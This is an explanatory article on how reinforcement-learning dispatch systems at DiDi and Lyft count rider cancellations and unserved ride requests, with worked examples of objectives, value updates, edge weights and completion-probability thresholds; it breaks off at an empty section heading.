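# Rider cancellations and unserved requests in reinforcement-learning dispatch for ride-hailing

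## How does a ride request get matched, and how can it fail?

Ride-hailing platforms such as DiDi, Uber and Lyft use a phone app to connect riders with available drivers. Dispatch, also called order matching, is the step in which the platform decides which driver to send to which rider. Qin, Tang and colleagues report in *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning* that DiDi handles more than 10 billion rides a year, so software has to make the decision. In 2017 DiDi began researching how to train part of that software with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves its decisions by tracking the rewards that followed earlier ones. Lyft rolled out its own system in 2021.

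A request is a rider's order for a trip, with an origin, a destination and a quoted fare. Many requests end without a completed trip, and any that do, for any reason, are called unserved requests.

### From quote to payment

The rider enters an origin and a destination, and the app shows a price. A rider who then closes the app has made no request, so the lost trip is not counted as an unserved request, even if the price was the reason.

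Once a rider submits a request, it joins a pool of open requests, which the platform compares with the available drivers every few seconds. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiDi's current system, which first discards driver-request pairs that break its rules, such as those on pickup distance and service range, and then chooses among the remaining pairs. A request in a suburb with few drivers may have no pairs left after the first step, in which case it waits.

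While a request waits for a match, the rider can withdraw it or it can time out. Both count as cancellations before assignment, because no driver has yet accepted. Their likelihood depends mainly on how long the rider has been waiting, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Ridesharing*, a survey by Qin, Zhu and Ye (2021). The survey adds that drivers usually stay on the platform for hours, while riders leave after a much shorter wait. In *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II*, Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues (2026) simulate Lyft's market and assume that in every three-second cycle an unmatched rider has a 1% chance of leaving and an idle driver a 0.1% chance. At those rates, about 18% of riders and 2% of drivers would leave within a minute if they stayed unmatched.

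If the platform picks a driver, it sends an offer. The driver can accept it, refuse it or let it lapse, which at Lyft takes perhaps ten or twenty seconds. If the driver refuses or the offer lapses, the request goes back into the pool. The rider has lost that time and may not know about the failed offer. How often this happens seems to vary a good deal. Around 2020, the DiDi team wrote that drivers seldom declined, because of the incentives DiDi paid them. Ekbatani and colleagues, writing about modern platforms in general, call the assumption of high acceptance rates increasingly untenable.

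Their proposed remedy, which Lyft has been moving towards, is to offer one request to several drivers at once. In the simulation, offering each request to up to three drivers cut the average time to a match from roughly 43 seconds to about 39 when the first driver to accept got the ride, and the number of matches rose. The simulation held drivers' willingness to accept fixed and assumed that nobody cancels after a match.

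Either side may still cancel between acceptance and pickup, which is called a cancellation after assignment. The rider may give up because the estimated arrival time is too long, or the driver may drop the job. If neither cancels, the driver picks up the rider, completes the trip and earns a fixed percentage of the fare. The driver is then free for another request, starting from the rider's destination.

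### Choosing the pairs

Uber at first matched each rider immediately with the closest free driver, according to its *Matching riders with drivers*. DiDi originally broadcast each request to every driver within a set radius and gave it to whoever accepted first. When DiDi replaced this with central assignment, the completion rate for requests improved by more than 10%, according to Ke, Xiao and colleagues (2019) in *Optimizing Online Matching for Ride-Sourcing Services with Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

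The large platforms now use batch matching: they collect open requests and free drivers for a few seconds and choose all the pairs together. An example from Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, an account of Lyft's system, shows why the short delay can pay. Rider 1 requests a trip at 6:00 and Rider 2 at 6:01. The pickup times are these, with a score in brackets that the next paragraphs explain:

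| | Rider 1 | Rider 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 3 minutes (17) | 10 minutes (10) |
| Driver B | 2 minutes (18) | 5 minutes (15) |

A platform that matches each request as it arrives sends Driver B to Rider 1 because B is closer. Driver A then goes to Rider 2, and the two pickups take 2 + 10 = 12 minutes in total. A platform that waits for both requests can send A to Rider 1 and B to Rider 2, which reduces the total to 3 + 5 = 8 minutes because Rider 2's pickup is five minutes shorter and Rider 1's is only one minute longer.

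To do this for thousands of people, the platform gives every possible pair of request *i* and driver *j* a score w<sub>ij</sub>, the edge weight. It then sets a<sub>ij</sub> to 1 for each pair it chooses and to 0 for the rest, so as to

maximise Σ w<sub>ij</sub> a<sub>ij</sub>, with Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> ≤ 1 for every request *i* and Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>ij</sub> ≤ 1 for every driver *j*.

In words, the goal is to make the total score as high as possible, with at most one driver per request and one request per driver. This is called an assignment problem, and a standard procedure, the Hungarian method, solves it quickly. The only judgement is in choosing the weights, which a designer can base on pickup distance, the fare, or, as DiDi came to do, an estimate of how much the trip adds to the driver's long-run earnings.

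The constraints are "at most one", so a batch can leave some requests without a driver. If each weight in the example were the negative of the pickup time in minutes, the highest possible total would be zero, achieved by sending no drivers. Ke and colleagues avoid this by adding a large constant to the value of every match. The scores in the table do the same, using 20 minus the pickup time in minutes. Sending A to Rider 1 and B to Rider 2 then scores 17 + 15 = 32, compared with 18 + 10 = 28 for the other arrangement.

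Now suppose Driver A logs off. Driver B scores 18 with Rider 1 and 15 with Rider 2, so the system matches Driver B with Rider 1 and leaves Rider 2 without a driver. This is common at DiDi, where open requests often outnumber free drivers within a batch. Rider 2's request returns in the next batch, along with any new requests. If the only new driver is six minutes from Rider 2 and four minutes from a new Rider 3, Rider 2 goes unmatched again. This repeats until Rider 2 gets a driver or cancels. A request that has missed four batches is treated the same as a new one in the fifth, unless the designer has included waiting time in the weight.

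### One driver's day as a learning problem

Scoring matches by pickup time alone leaves out what happens to the driver after the trip. A trip to the airport and a trip to an empty suburb may start at the same kerb but leave the driver with very different prospects. Dispatch systems can use reinforcement learning to estimate those prospects, and its terms are easiest to learn by following one driver.

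Azagirre and colleagues imagine a driver who logs on in Oakland, California, at 7 am. That place and time are the driver's *state*. DiDi divides the map into hexagons and the day into slots of a few minutes, and its later models add local supply and demand to the state. The *action* is to serve a particular request or to stay idle. Suppose the platform matches the driver to a 40-minute trip to San Francisco that pays $45. The *reward* is $45, whereas staying idle would earn zero. The driver's next state is San Francisco at about 7:40, and the process repeats from there.

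A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The *agent* is the learner whose rewards the method adds up. The word "agent" is slightly misleading here because the platform picks the action and the driver only accepts or refuses it.

The driver value function, V(s), estimates how much a free driver in state *s* will go on to earn. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am makes $300 before logging off and another makes $150, the estimate for that state is their average, $225. The estimate depends on the matching policy, since a different policy would send drivers to different places. It also changes with the time of day. In one large Chinese city, DiDi's values before the morning rush were higher in the suburbs, where many riders were about to leave for the centre. Before the evening rush, the reverse was true.

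Most systems also *discount* later earnings. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per hour, a $20 fare two hours away counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × $20 = $16.20. Discounting also helps riders a little, because a long drive to the pickup delays the fare and everything after it, which lowers a distant driver's score.

A platform could in principle calculate these values exactly if it knew the probability of every future request. It does not. Reinforcement learning estimates values from sampled experience instead, a difference that Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, treats as the main dividing line between it and older planning methods. The usual technique in dispatch is *temporal-difference learning*, which corrects the estimate for one state by means of the estimate for the next:

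V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ<sup>d</sup> V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here *r* is the reward, *d* the length of the trip, *s′* the state where it ends and α the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. Suppose the current estimates are $225 for Oakland at 7 am and $210 for San Francisco at 7:40. Forty minutes of discounting reduces the $210 to about $196. Adding the $45 reward gives $241 for the Oakland state, about $16 more than the current estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises by about $1.60. The same formula applies to idle time, with *r* set to zero. This usually lowers the estimate, so places where drivers sit without work gradually lose value.

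DiDi's system learned in this way from stored records, such as a month of trips and idle movements by all its drivers. Lyft's system learns as it runs and treats each idle step as lasting four seconds. Both systems use the learned values to set the edge weights, and the assignment solver still chooses the pairs.

### Why the driver is the agent

The number of possible actions makes it hard to treat the platform as the agent, even though the platform makes the decisions. A single action would be a complete set of request-driver pairs for the whole batch. Ten requests and ten drivers, all within reach of one another, can be paired in 3,628,800 ways. Twenty requests and twenty drivers can be paired in more than two quintillion ways, and a city has far more than twenty of each.

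Treating each driver as an agent reduces each decision to choosing one request or none. It also suits the DiDi team's goal of maximizing the total income of all drivers, because that total is the sum of each driver's earnings. The team could train one shared value function on all drivers' records and apply it to any driver online. This is an approximation, since the shared function describes an average driver and does not model how drivers affect one another. The batch constraints prevent the worst resulting error, which is sending two drivers to the same request.

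Drivers also stay in the system longer than riders. A driver's shift is a long chain of linked decisions, which temporal-difference learning needs, while a request lasts minutes and the rider may not appear again that day.

Still, other choices of agent are workable. Ke and colleagues make each request an agent until it gets a driver or the rider cancels. Its state includes the time the rider has already waited, and a successful match earns a constant, which doesn't depend on the fare, minus the pickup time. *Timing the Match* (2025) instead makes a central match-maker the agent. Both designs avoid the explosion in the number of possible actions because the agent decides only whether to match now or later, while the solver decides which driver goes to which rider.

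*EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026) describes a DiDi system, now live in Brazil, that briefly holds back unpromising driver-request pairs in case a better match appears. Its reward departs from the usual pattern. A completed trip scores +1, while a rider's cancellation scores a penalty, whether it comes before or after a driver accepts. That penalty is heavier than the one for a driver's cancellation. In a three-week test in five cities, rider cancellations fell by about 2% at both stages.

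That is an exception, because most research and most platforms use order revenue as the reward, according to *A multi-functional simulation platform for on-demand ride service operations* (2023). If a rider waits five minutes and gives up after a driver has accepted and set off, the wasted drive still takes up part of that driver's day. If no driver had accepted, the request takes up no driver's time. The free drivers nearby are idle and receive a reward of zero, exactly as they would if the rider had never made the request.

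Platforms still have reasons to care about that rider. Riders who are let down often enough go elsewhere, and Lyft's engineers call the failure to find a driver "arguably a rider's worst experience". Better prospects for drivers can also mean better service. When Lyft tested its earnings-based system in 2021, the share of requests for which it found no driver fell by 13%. But that figure is an average over all requests, so it could improve even if some riders did worse. A failed request hurts the rider, whose reward the system does not count.

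## How does DiDi's value-based matching count a request that is never served?

Between 2018 and 2020, DiDi's researchers published the design that brought driver values into the company's live matching. *Large-Scale Order Dispatch in On-Demand Ride-Hailing Platforms* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced it with a table that holds one value for each place and time. *A Deep Value-network Based Approach for Multi-Driver Order Dispatching* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2021, first presented in 2019) replaced the table with a neural network called CVNet. Qin and colleagues (2020) described the whole system, and their appendix gives the fullest set of formulas. DiDi has since moved on to other systems, such as GenMatch, so this section describes the company's practice around 2020. Later research still starts from the same formulas, which show exactly where the calculation could have included a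 lost rider.

### What the system sets out to maximise

Suppose riders submit N requests in a day. Qin and colleagues look for the matching policy π that maximises the day's total fares:

J(π) = Σ p<sub>i</sub>(π), summed over all requests *i* = 1, …, N

Drivers receive a fixed share of each fare, so the policy that maximises fares also maximises drivers' total income. The fare p<sub>i</sub> depends on the policy because a rider whose driver is too far away may cancel, and a cancelled request has a fare of zero in the formula.

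An unserved request adds zero to the objective, whether the rider cancelled after ten seconds or waited through fifteen minutes of failed batches. The policy misses out on the fare, which is some reason to serve the rider, but it receives no further penalty. A day on which the platform serves one $40 trip and leaves four $10 requests unserved therefore scores the same as a day on which it serves the four $10 requests and leaves the $40 one unserved.

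Qin and colleagues argue that the goal also helps riders. If the number of drivers and their hours online are fixed, each driver's day divides into carrying passengers, driving to pickups and idling, so more time carrying passengers means less time on the other two. Shorter pickups make riders less likely to cancel. This is right, but it accounts only for drivers' time, so it leaves out the minutes a rider waits before any driver accepts.

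The team set a separate goal for passengers, which was to minimise the average pickup distance:

(1/N<sup>+</sup>) Σ distance<sub>i</sub>, summed over the N<sup>+</sup> requests that received a driver

The average uses pickup distance rather than waiting time because the distance is available at the moment of assignment, whereas the system has to predict the wait. An unserved request that never got a driver is missing from this average. For example, if three riders' drivers would come from 0.4, 0.8 and 1.8 km away, serving all three gives an average of 1 km. Leaving the third unserved lowers the average to 0.6 km, which looks like an improvement.

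Two other metrics do reflect lost riders. The answer rate, which DiDi calls the response rate, is here the share of all submitted requests that the platform assigns to a driver. The completion rate, which DiDi calls the fulfilment rate, is the share of all submitted requests that end in a finished trip. The team monitored both rates and used them to compare algorithms, so an engineer could see from them that a policy was losing riders. But neither rate was used in the learning or the matching, so they did not affect which rider got the next driver.

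### What drivers' records can teach

The driver value function connects the objective, which covers a whole day, to the scores used in matching every few seconds. In the table version, the driver's state *s* consists only of place and time, so it doesn't include the number of waiting riders. Its value falls to zero at the end of the day because nothing after that is counted.

A trip lasts many time steps, so DiDi's model spreads the fare evenly over the trip and discounts each part. This makes it a *semi-Markov* decision process, one in which actions take different lengths of time. For a fare *r*, a pickup drive of *e* steps and a trip of *d* steps, the reward becomes

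r̂ = γ<sup>e</sup> × (r/d) × (1 + γ + … + γ<sup>d−1</sup>)

With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per step, a $30 trip lasting three steps counts as $10 + $9 + $8.10 = $27.10 if the driver is already at the pickup point. A two-step pickup drive multiplies that by 0.81, reducing it to $21.95. DiDi uses this discounted reward in TD(0), the simplest temporal-difference update, and multiplies the next state's value by γ<sup>e+d</sup>, where e+d is the number of steps in the pickup drive and trip combined.

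This update uses records of what drivers did. Tang and colleagues collected a month of them in each of four cities, with between 5 million and 30 million transitions per city, each with a starting state, a fare and an end state. The records include a driver's idle time before the next job, with a fare of zero, but not requests that riders abandon before any driver accepts. A cancellation after assignment should appear in the data, since the driver's time passes without a fare, but neither Tang and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues explain how it is handled.

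Unserved requests can still affect the values indirectly, in a way that favours riders. Where many requests are waiting, a driver who has just dropped off a passenger finds the next job almost at once. The idle spells recorded in that area are therefore short, which raises its value. Trips that end there then score higher and bring in more drivers. Tang and colleagues give a similar explanation for the higher answer rate in their live tests, saying that drivers' positions had come to match more closely the places where requests appear.

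This works only for places and times that drivers visit. Tong, Shi and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Optimization Meets Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that a city 20 km across, cut into 500-metre squares and ten-minute slots, has 230,400 combinations of place and time. One driver serves perhaps 20 to 30 requests a day. Pooling all drivers' records helps a great deal, but the table still cannot generalise to places and times no driver has visited, which Qin and colleagues list as a weakness. In their published algorithm, every value starts at zero and changes only when a record arrives. Taken literally, the algorithm scores a trip ending at an unvisited place and time as if the driver's day ended on arrival.

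Training also creates a feedback loop, because each policy produces the records that train the next one every few days or weeks. An area that the matching passes over therefore yields few records that could correct its estimated value. It is hard to say how much this mattered in practice. CVNet should have reduced the problem because it describes each location by overlapping hexagons of several sizes, so the estimate for a cell with few records also draws on records from the surrounding area.

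The full version of CVNet also added the day of the week to the driver's state, along with counts of trip queries, requests and empty drivers in the surrounding area over the previous minute. An unserved request could therefore show up directly, as one more in a count. However, the live counts apply only to the driver's current location. Conditions at the destination on arrival are unknown, so a second network supplies a value averaged over past conditions there. As a result, the counts raise or lower all of one driver's scores together and cannot change how the requests rank against each other for that driver. The live tests used a simpler model, CVNet Basic, because of restrictions in DiDi's online system. This model had neither the counts nor the multiple sizes of hexagon.

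### The score of a driver-request pair

The matching uses the advantage as its edge weight. For request *i* and driver *j*,

w<sub>ij</sub> = r̂<sub>ij</sub> + γ<sup>e+d</sup> V(s′) − V(s<sub>j</sub>)

where s<sub>j</sub> is the driver's present state and s′ is the place and time of the drop-off. A longer pickup drive lowers both of the first two terms.

The last term began as a way to save computing time, according to *タクシー配車アルゴリズムへの強化学習活用*, a slide summary of DiDi's research by Okumura (2019), an engineer at the Japanese company DeNA. Xu and colleagues' matching problem at first contained two dummy partners, one for drivers who stay idle and one for requests that stay unmatched, which made it slower to solve. An idle driver was worth about V(s<sub>j</sub>), the driver's future earnings. Subtracting that amount from each of the driver's edges makes idling worth zero, so the solver can leave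 the dummies out.

DiDi's value-based matching gives no value to a rider who stays waiting. It leaves out the dummy option for an unmatched request without subtracting that option's value from the request's possible matches, which is harmless only if an unmatched request is worth zero. The method does value a driver who stays idle, at what that driver can expect to earn later.

None of the three terms contains the rider's waiting time, so a request gets no extra priority for the batches it has already missed. If no driver is free when a request comes in, Qin and colleagues' definitions also move the request's time forward to the next moment when one is, so the model does not count the wait before then.

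CVNet's version of the weight has a fourth term, Ω·U<sub>ij</sub>, in which U<sub>ij</sub> measures the experience of the driver and the rider and Ω sets how much that matters. Tang and colleagues give the negative of the pickup distance as an example of U. In their simulations, changing Ω traded driver income against shorter pickups. The paper leaves the contents of U open, so a designer could also include the rider's waiting time. But U is defined for a driver-rider pair and adds nothing to the total if the solver does not choose that pair. With pickup distance as U, the term therefore improves the ride only for someone who gets a driver.

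The live system also had rules that were not in the formulas. One limited pickup distance to about 2 km, according to Tang and colleagues. Qin and colleagues also list "order priority levels" among the business requirements that engineers had to meet, often by adjusting the model's results. Such a rule could have given priority to riders who had waited a long time, but the paper doesn't describe one that did.

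According to Okumura, Holler and colleagues at DiDi described each open request by six numbers, including the time the rider had waited, in *Deep Q-Learning Approaches to Dynamic Multi-Driver Dispatching and Repositioning* (2018). That system ran only in simulation, and its reward was still the fare. Tong and colleagues later added a probability of cancellation that rises with pickup distance, but only for requests that already have a driver.

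### Does the advantage stop the system from ignoring short trips?

Before it had learned values, DiDi scored each driver-request pair by the negative of the pickup distance. Qin and colleagues at DiDi explain that the company did not score by fare because, when open requests outnumber free drivers, the solver would in effect rank requests by price and send drivers to the highest-priced ones. That could lengthen pickups and would produce "short trips that the system ignores repeatedly".

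In *Rethinking Technique report*, a later paper from DiDi, Pan, Xu and colleagues also object to scoring by price alone, but because it is shortsighted and costs the platform revenue. A new score could fix the revenue problem and still leave the same riders waiting, so the two objections lead to different tests of a replacement.

Although the advantage brings the fare back into the score, the old problem mostly does not return for short trips as such. For example, a driver with five hours left who typically earns $20 an hour has a present value of $100, ignoring discounting and differences between places. Both pickups take five minutes.

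| | Time used, with pickup | Fare | Value afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long trip | 60 minutes | $25 | $80 | 25 + 80 − 100 = $5 |
| Short trip | 15 minutes | $8 | $95 | 8 + 95 − 100 = $3 |

The long trip's fare is more than three times the short trip's, but its advantage is only $2 higher because the short trip leaves the driver free 45 minutes earlier. If the long trip paid $22, its advantage would be $2, less than the short trip's. In effect, the formula compares each fare with what the driver would ordinarily earn in the same time. With a fixed starting charge, short trips would pay more per minute and could have the higher advantage.

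Short trips have less margin for other problems. Five more minutes of pickup lowers either trip's score by $1.67, which is a third of the long trip's score and over half of the short trip's. A destination where the next job takes six minutes longer to arrive lowers the score by another $2. Together, these push the short trip's score below zero, so a matching that may leave drivers and riders unpaired gets a higher total score by not pairing these two.

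DiDi's team had in mind the harder case, in which requests outnumber drivers. If every driver in the batch will get a job, the solver subtracts the same total of driver values whichever requests it picks, so the subtraction doesn't affect which requests it chooses, as Qin and colleagues note. It then ranks requests by fare plus the discounted value of the destination, limited by which drivers are near which riders. This is better than ranking by price alone because it accounts for time on the road, since a driver who finishes later has less of the day left. But waiting doesn't raise a request's score, so a request at the bottom of the ranking in one batch will tend to be near the bottom in the next. The riders at risk are now those whose trips pay poorly for the time they take, whose pickup is far away, or whose destination offers drivers little further work.

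In a small simulation that Okumura summarises, Xu and colleagues compared scoring matches by distance, by immediate fare, and by fare plus future value. On a grid of 9 by 9 cells over 20 time steps, riders placed 100 requests for every 25, 50 or 75 drivers, and a waiting rider cancelled after a random time averaging 2.5 steps. Scoring by fare plus future value earned the most revenue and served the largest share of requests, even with drivers scarce and riders impatient. Its pickups were shorter than under fare-only scoring but longer than under distance scoring. We cannot tell from the answer rate alone whether the requests that still failed were disproportionately the short ones.

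### Fairness to drivers

Qin and colleagues make a claim about fairness to drivers, which is easy to misread as a claim about riders. It concerns the term −V(s<sub>j</sub>), which subtracts the value of the driver's current location. Suppose a request is worth $110 in fare and later earnings, and two free drivers are equally close. One is in a spot worth $100, and the other is just across a cell boundary in a spot worth $90. The advantages are $10 and $20, so the driver with poorer prospects gets the job. Total income is the same or higher, and the driver who would otherwise have sat in a slow area has work. The team calls this desirable because it "promotes fairness" and improves drivers' experience of the platform.

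This holds when free drivers outnumber open requests. That is the opposite of the situation in which riders are most likely to go without.

In the slides for their 2019 conference talk, Tang and colleagues compare two riders with the same fare and pickup distance, one heading for a "hot" area and one for a "cold" area, and ask which to serve. They then compare two drivers, one in a hot area and one in a cold area, and ask which to send. The stated aim in both cases is to reduce drivers' idle time. Under the formula, the driver in the cold area gets the job, and the rider heading for the cold area is not chosen.

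A rider who *starts* in a cold area may benefit a little from the driver rule. A free driver nearby has a low current value, so almost any trip is an improvement and the pair is unlikely to score below zero. But if two riders want that driver, the formula subtracts the same amount from both scores, and the rider with the better fare and destination still gets the driver.

### What the live tests measured

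By 2020, the table version was running in more than 20 major Chinese cities. Before that rollout, it had raised revenue and the completion rate by 0.5 to 5% in live tests against distance-based matching, according to Okumura's summary. DiDi then tested CVNet in three cities against the matching policy already in use there.

Testing a matching policy is awkward because two of them cannot share a city. They would compete for the same drivers, and each would disturb the other's results. DiDi's answer was to alternate. One policy ran for three hours, the other for the next three, and the order reversed from one day to the next. These were the relative gains that Tang and colleagues reported for CVNet Basic:

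| City | Answer rate | Completion rate | Total driver income |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (southern China) | +0.60% | +0.49% | +0.73% |
| C (northern China) | +1.16% | +1.11% | +0.93% |
| D (eastern China) | +1.39% | +1.20% | +1.65% |

Qin and colleagues estimate that the improvement, though small in percentage terms, could be equivalent to hundreds of thousands of orders a day across China. The number of drivers did not depend on the policy, so these extra orders would come from riders the same fleet would otherwise have missed.

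Tang and colleagues take the rise in completion rate, shown in the second column, as a sign that fewer people cancelled after a driver had accepted. Whether it is depends on what the rate is a share of, which their paper does not define. If it is a share of all requests, as in Qin and colleagues' account, it should rise in proportion to the answer rate even when cancellations after assignment do not change. It rose slightly less than that in all three cities, so on this definition the share of *assigned* requests that ended in a trip fell by between 0.05% and 0.2%, which is small enough to be noise. The whole gain would then come from finding drivers for more people, with no sign that riders who had a driver became less likely to cancel.

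Qin and colleagues point out that, in the alternating design, one policy can benefit from where the other left the drivers. A policy that looks ahead to the end of the day may have drivers in good positions just before noon, but the fares they go on to earn count toward the rival policy that takes over at noon. This probably makes the measured gains too small. The design also hides lasting effects on riders. Someone who deletes the app after three failed requests in the morning is absent in the afternoon under either policy, so the loss counts equally against both.

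The published results are also citywide totals, with no breakdown by trip length, destination or pickup area. City C's gain of about 1.2% in the answer rate could come from slightly better service for everyone. If all areas started from the same answer rate, it could also come from a 2% rise for nine-tenths of requests and a 6% fall for the rest.

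## How do DiDi and Lyft use predictions that a rider will cancel?

The advantage formula values a match at the full fare as soon as the platform makes it, even though some riders will cancel before the driver arrives. DiDi's next published system, V1D3, did the same. DiDi's 2022 system and Lyft's system both replaced this assumption with a prediction of whether the trip will happen. The prediction makes estimates of drivers' earnings more accurate, but it also gives the platform a new reason to pass over riders it expects to cancel.

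### V1D3 counts every match as a trip

In *Value Function is All You Need*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed V1D3 to react faster than CVNet, which learned from a month of stored records. V1D3 adjusts its driver values after every matching round, about every two seconds. It also blends them with values learned from past records a few times a day.

The update treats every driver as either on a trip or idle, with no case for a driver whose rider cancels. If a rider with a $30 fare cancels two minutes after the match, the published update has already credited the driver's location with $30. The edge weight also includes the full fare, with no adjustment for the probability that the trip is completed.

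DiDi tested V1D3 in simulations of three cities, on weekdays and at weekends, in which the chance of a cancellation depended on the pickup distance. Compared with matching by pickup distance, V1D3 raised the answer rate by 1.6% to 4.9%, but the completion rate by only 0.5% to 3.0%. If both rates are shares of all requests, as in DiDi's other papers, the share of *accepted* requests that ended in a trip fell by 1% to 1.8%. In one city on weekdays, serving the highest fares first found drivers for 1.2% more requests than distance matching but completed 1.4% fewer trips.

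### Averaging over a trip and a cancellation

Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, add the missing outcome. Their system, RLW, uses a model trained on past data to predict p<sub>c</sub>, the completion probability of each driver-request pair. It then moves the value of the driver's location towards

p<sub>c</sub> × (r + γV(s′)) + (1 − p<sub>c</sub>) × (0 + γV(s))

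The first part covers a completed trip, with fare *r* and destination *s′*. The second covers a failed match, after which the driver has earned nothing and is still at *s*.

Suppose a driver is in an area worth $100 and the platform offers a $20 trip to an area worth $90. Ignoring discounting, if the trip is certain to be completed, the target is $110, which is $10 above the current value. If the trip has a 0.5 probability of being completed, the target is 0.5 × $110 + 0.5 × $100 = $105, so the correction is half as large. Rawat describes a likely cancellation as moving the target toward the value of staying in place.

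The team used a prediction because learning from actual outcomes would require a fast and reliable report on every match, which they found hard to build. The system therefore updates its values before it knows the outcome. Two riders with a predicted cancellation probability of 0.5 have the same effect on the values, even if one takes the trip and the other cancels.

The formula also understates the harm of a cancellation. It counts the driver's loss as one step of discounting, although the driver may have spent five minutes on the way to the pickup, and it leaves out the rider's lost time.

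An area where matches often fail will gradually get a lower value. If the trip above started in an area with a completion probability of 0.9, the correction would be $9 instead of $5. Trips that *end* in the less reliable area score lower, so fewer drivers finish there. The next riders there could then wait longer for pickup and cancel more often. Nobody has published a measurement of how strong this feedback loop is.

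The predicted completion probability also covers the driver's decision to accept, so a patient rider can get a low probability because drivers tend to refuse trips to that destination. DiDi's later production pipeline predicted driver acceptance, rider cancellation and driver cancellation separately, according to Liu and colleagues, whose GenMatch system replaced it.

### Completion probability in the edge weight

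RLW also multiplies the score of each driver-request pair by its completion probability:

w = p<sub>c</sub> × [ a·r\* + b·(γV(s′) − V(s))\* − c·f\* ]

Here *f* is a penalty, based on pickup distance in the published tests, and *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each term matters. The asterisks mean that the system has rescaled each term to between 0 and 1. If the expression in brackets equals 0.8 for one rider, and that rider's completion probability is 0.5, the score is 0.40. A second rider with values of 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.45, so the second rider gets the driver.

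The team chose the weights by running many simulations to maximize a goal such as total driver income. In City I, the largest in the study, the weight on the fare fell from 0.43 at the start of the day to 0.008 at the end, while the weight on location values rose to match. The team attributes this to the location values being unreliable until the system has data from enough of the day's trips. As a result, a low fare counts against a rider most in the morning, and an unattractive destination does so most in the evening.

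A distant pickup can lower the score in two ways, through the penalty and because riders are more likely to cancel when the driver is far away. The weight on the penalty rose from 0.22 to 0.55 over the day in City II, which had the highest cancellation rate, but stayed below 0.01 in City I.

In one respect, this formula is better for riders than the plain advantage. The rescaled fare and location terms are never negative, so with City I's tiny penalty almost every pair scores above zero, and the solver gains nothing by leaving a free driver and a reachable rider unpaired. A low-scoring rider goes unmatched only when another rider can use the same driver.

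The way the system handles fares may also help riders with short trips. It replaces each fare with a rolling average for the area where the trip starts, so that promotions and price surges don't distort the driver values. The published algorithm also uses that average in the edge weight, which would give an $8 trip and a $25 trip from the same spot the same fare term. The paper's text is less clear, because it also describes this term as the request's own price.

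The completion probability answers only one of the two questions that matter for an impatient rider. It predicts what will happen if the platform sends a driver now, but not what will happen if the rider has to keep waiting. Imagine one free driver, a second driver who will be free in a minute, and two riders who are otherwise equal:

| | Chance of a completed trip once matched | Chance of still being there in a minute |
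|---|---|---|
| Rider A | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Rider B | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Under RLW's weight, the first driver goes to Rider A. Half the time, Rider B leaves before the second driver is free, so the expected number of completed trips is 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.25. Serving Rider B first would give 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6, so in this example the first driver should go to the rider more likely to leave while waiting.

### Removing pairs that will probably fail

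Multiplying by the completion probability lowers a pair's score but keeps the pair as a candidate. The 2022 design also deletes every pair whose probability is at or below a threshold before the solver runs. A failed match loses a fare and wastes a drive, and Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues argue that most possible matches in some batches are likely to fail.

Suppose a rider on the edge of a city has two drivers in range, with completion probabilities of 0.20 and 0.25. If the threshold is 0.3, the system deletes both rider-driver pairs and the rider can't be matched in that batch, even if both drivers have nothing else to do. A $100 fare wouldn't help, because the system applies the threshold before it considers the fare.

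The threshold changes over time. A *bandit algorithm*, which repeatedly picks one of several options and learns which pays best, chooses among 41 values between 0 and 0.3. Every 60 seconds it calculates

completion rate + 0.1 × answer rate

and credits the result to the threshold in use. It then picks the threshold with the best record, plus a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Older results gradually lose weight, so the choice can follow changes in traffic. (Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues once call the first term the "cancellation rate", but this must be a slip, since they define it as the completion rate and use it as something to maximise.)

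Both rates are shares of all requests, so an unserved request lowers the result. This improves on an objective made up only of fares because it gives a lost $8 trip the same weight as a lost $40 trip. When drivers are plentiful, deleting the remote rider's pairs has no benefit and may lose a trip, so the algorithm should learn to lower the threshold.

When drivers are scarce, the same objective can favour leaving some riders without a driver. Suppose that 1,000 people request a ride. With a low threshold, drivers accept 700 requests and complete 560, for a result of 0.56 + 0.07 = 0.63. With a higher threshold, they accept 660 and complete 580, for a result of 0.58 + 0.066 = 0.646. The algorithm therefore chooses the higher threshold, with which 20 more people complete a trip but 40 fewer get a driver. The result is the same whether the people without a driver are spread across the city or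 all live in the same suburb.

The whole city also shares one threshold. The team expects a high threshold to suit rush hour, when there are many possible matches. That is reasonable for the centre, but the same threshold applies to a suburban rider who has only two drivers available, both far away.

DiDi could not use this part of the design at scale because its systems had no simple way to supply the two rates in near real time. Even with that data, the completion rate in any one minute would mostly reflect earlier thresholds, because a trip lasts much longer than a minute. The live results below therefore do not test deleting pairs.

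The closest live evidence on deleting unpromising rider-driver pairs comes from DiDi's EXHOLD in Brazil, which delays them instead. EXHOLD sorts pairs into four tiers and holds each tier for a different time, up to 30 seconds. Liu and colleagues compared it with DiDi's previous rules, which used thresholds on several predictions to decide which pairs to hold and for how long, and found that EXHOLD raised completed trips by 0.49%. Holding only the worst tier reduced completed trips by 1.68% when the delay was fixed at 10 seconds and by 2.74% when it was fixed at 30 seconds. Deleting those pairs outright could plausibly lose even more trips.

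EXHOLD holds pairs more often late at night and in areas with few requests, and the pairs it holds tend to have longer pickups. A hold applies to one driver-request pair, so another driver can still take the request, but a rider with only one driver nearby has to wait. At the rate Ekbatani and colleagues assume for Lyft, about 10% of unmatched riders would leave during a 30-second hold. DiDi limits needless holds to 1% of the matches that would have led to a trip, but that limit applies to the total, so most of those holds could fall in the same few areas.

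### Special rules for very long waits

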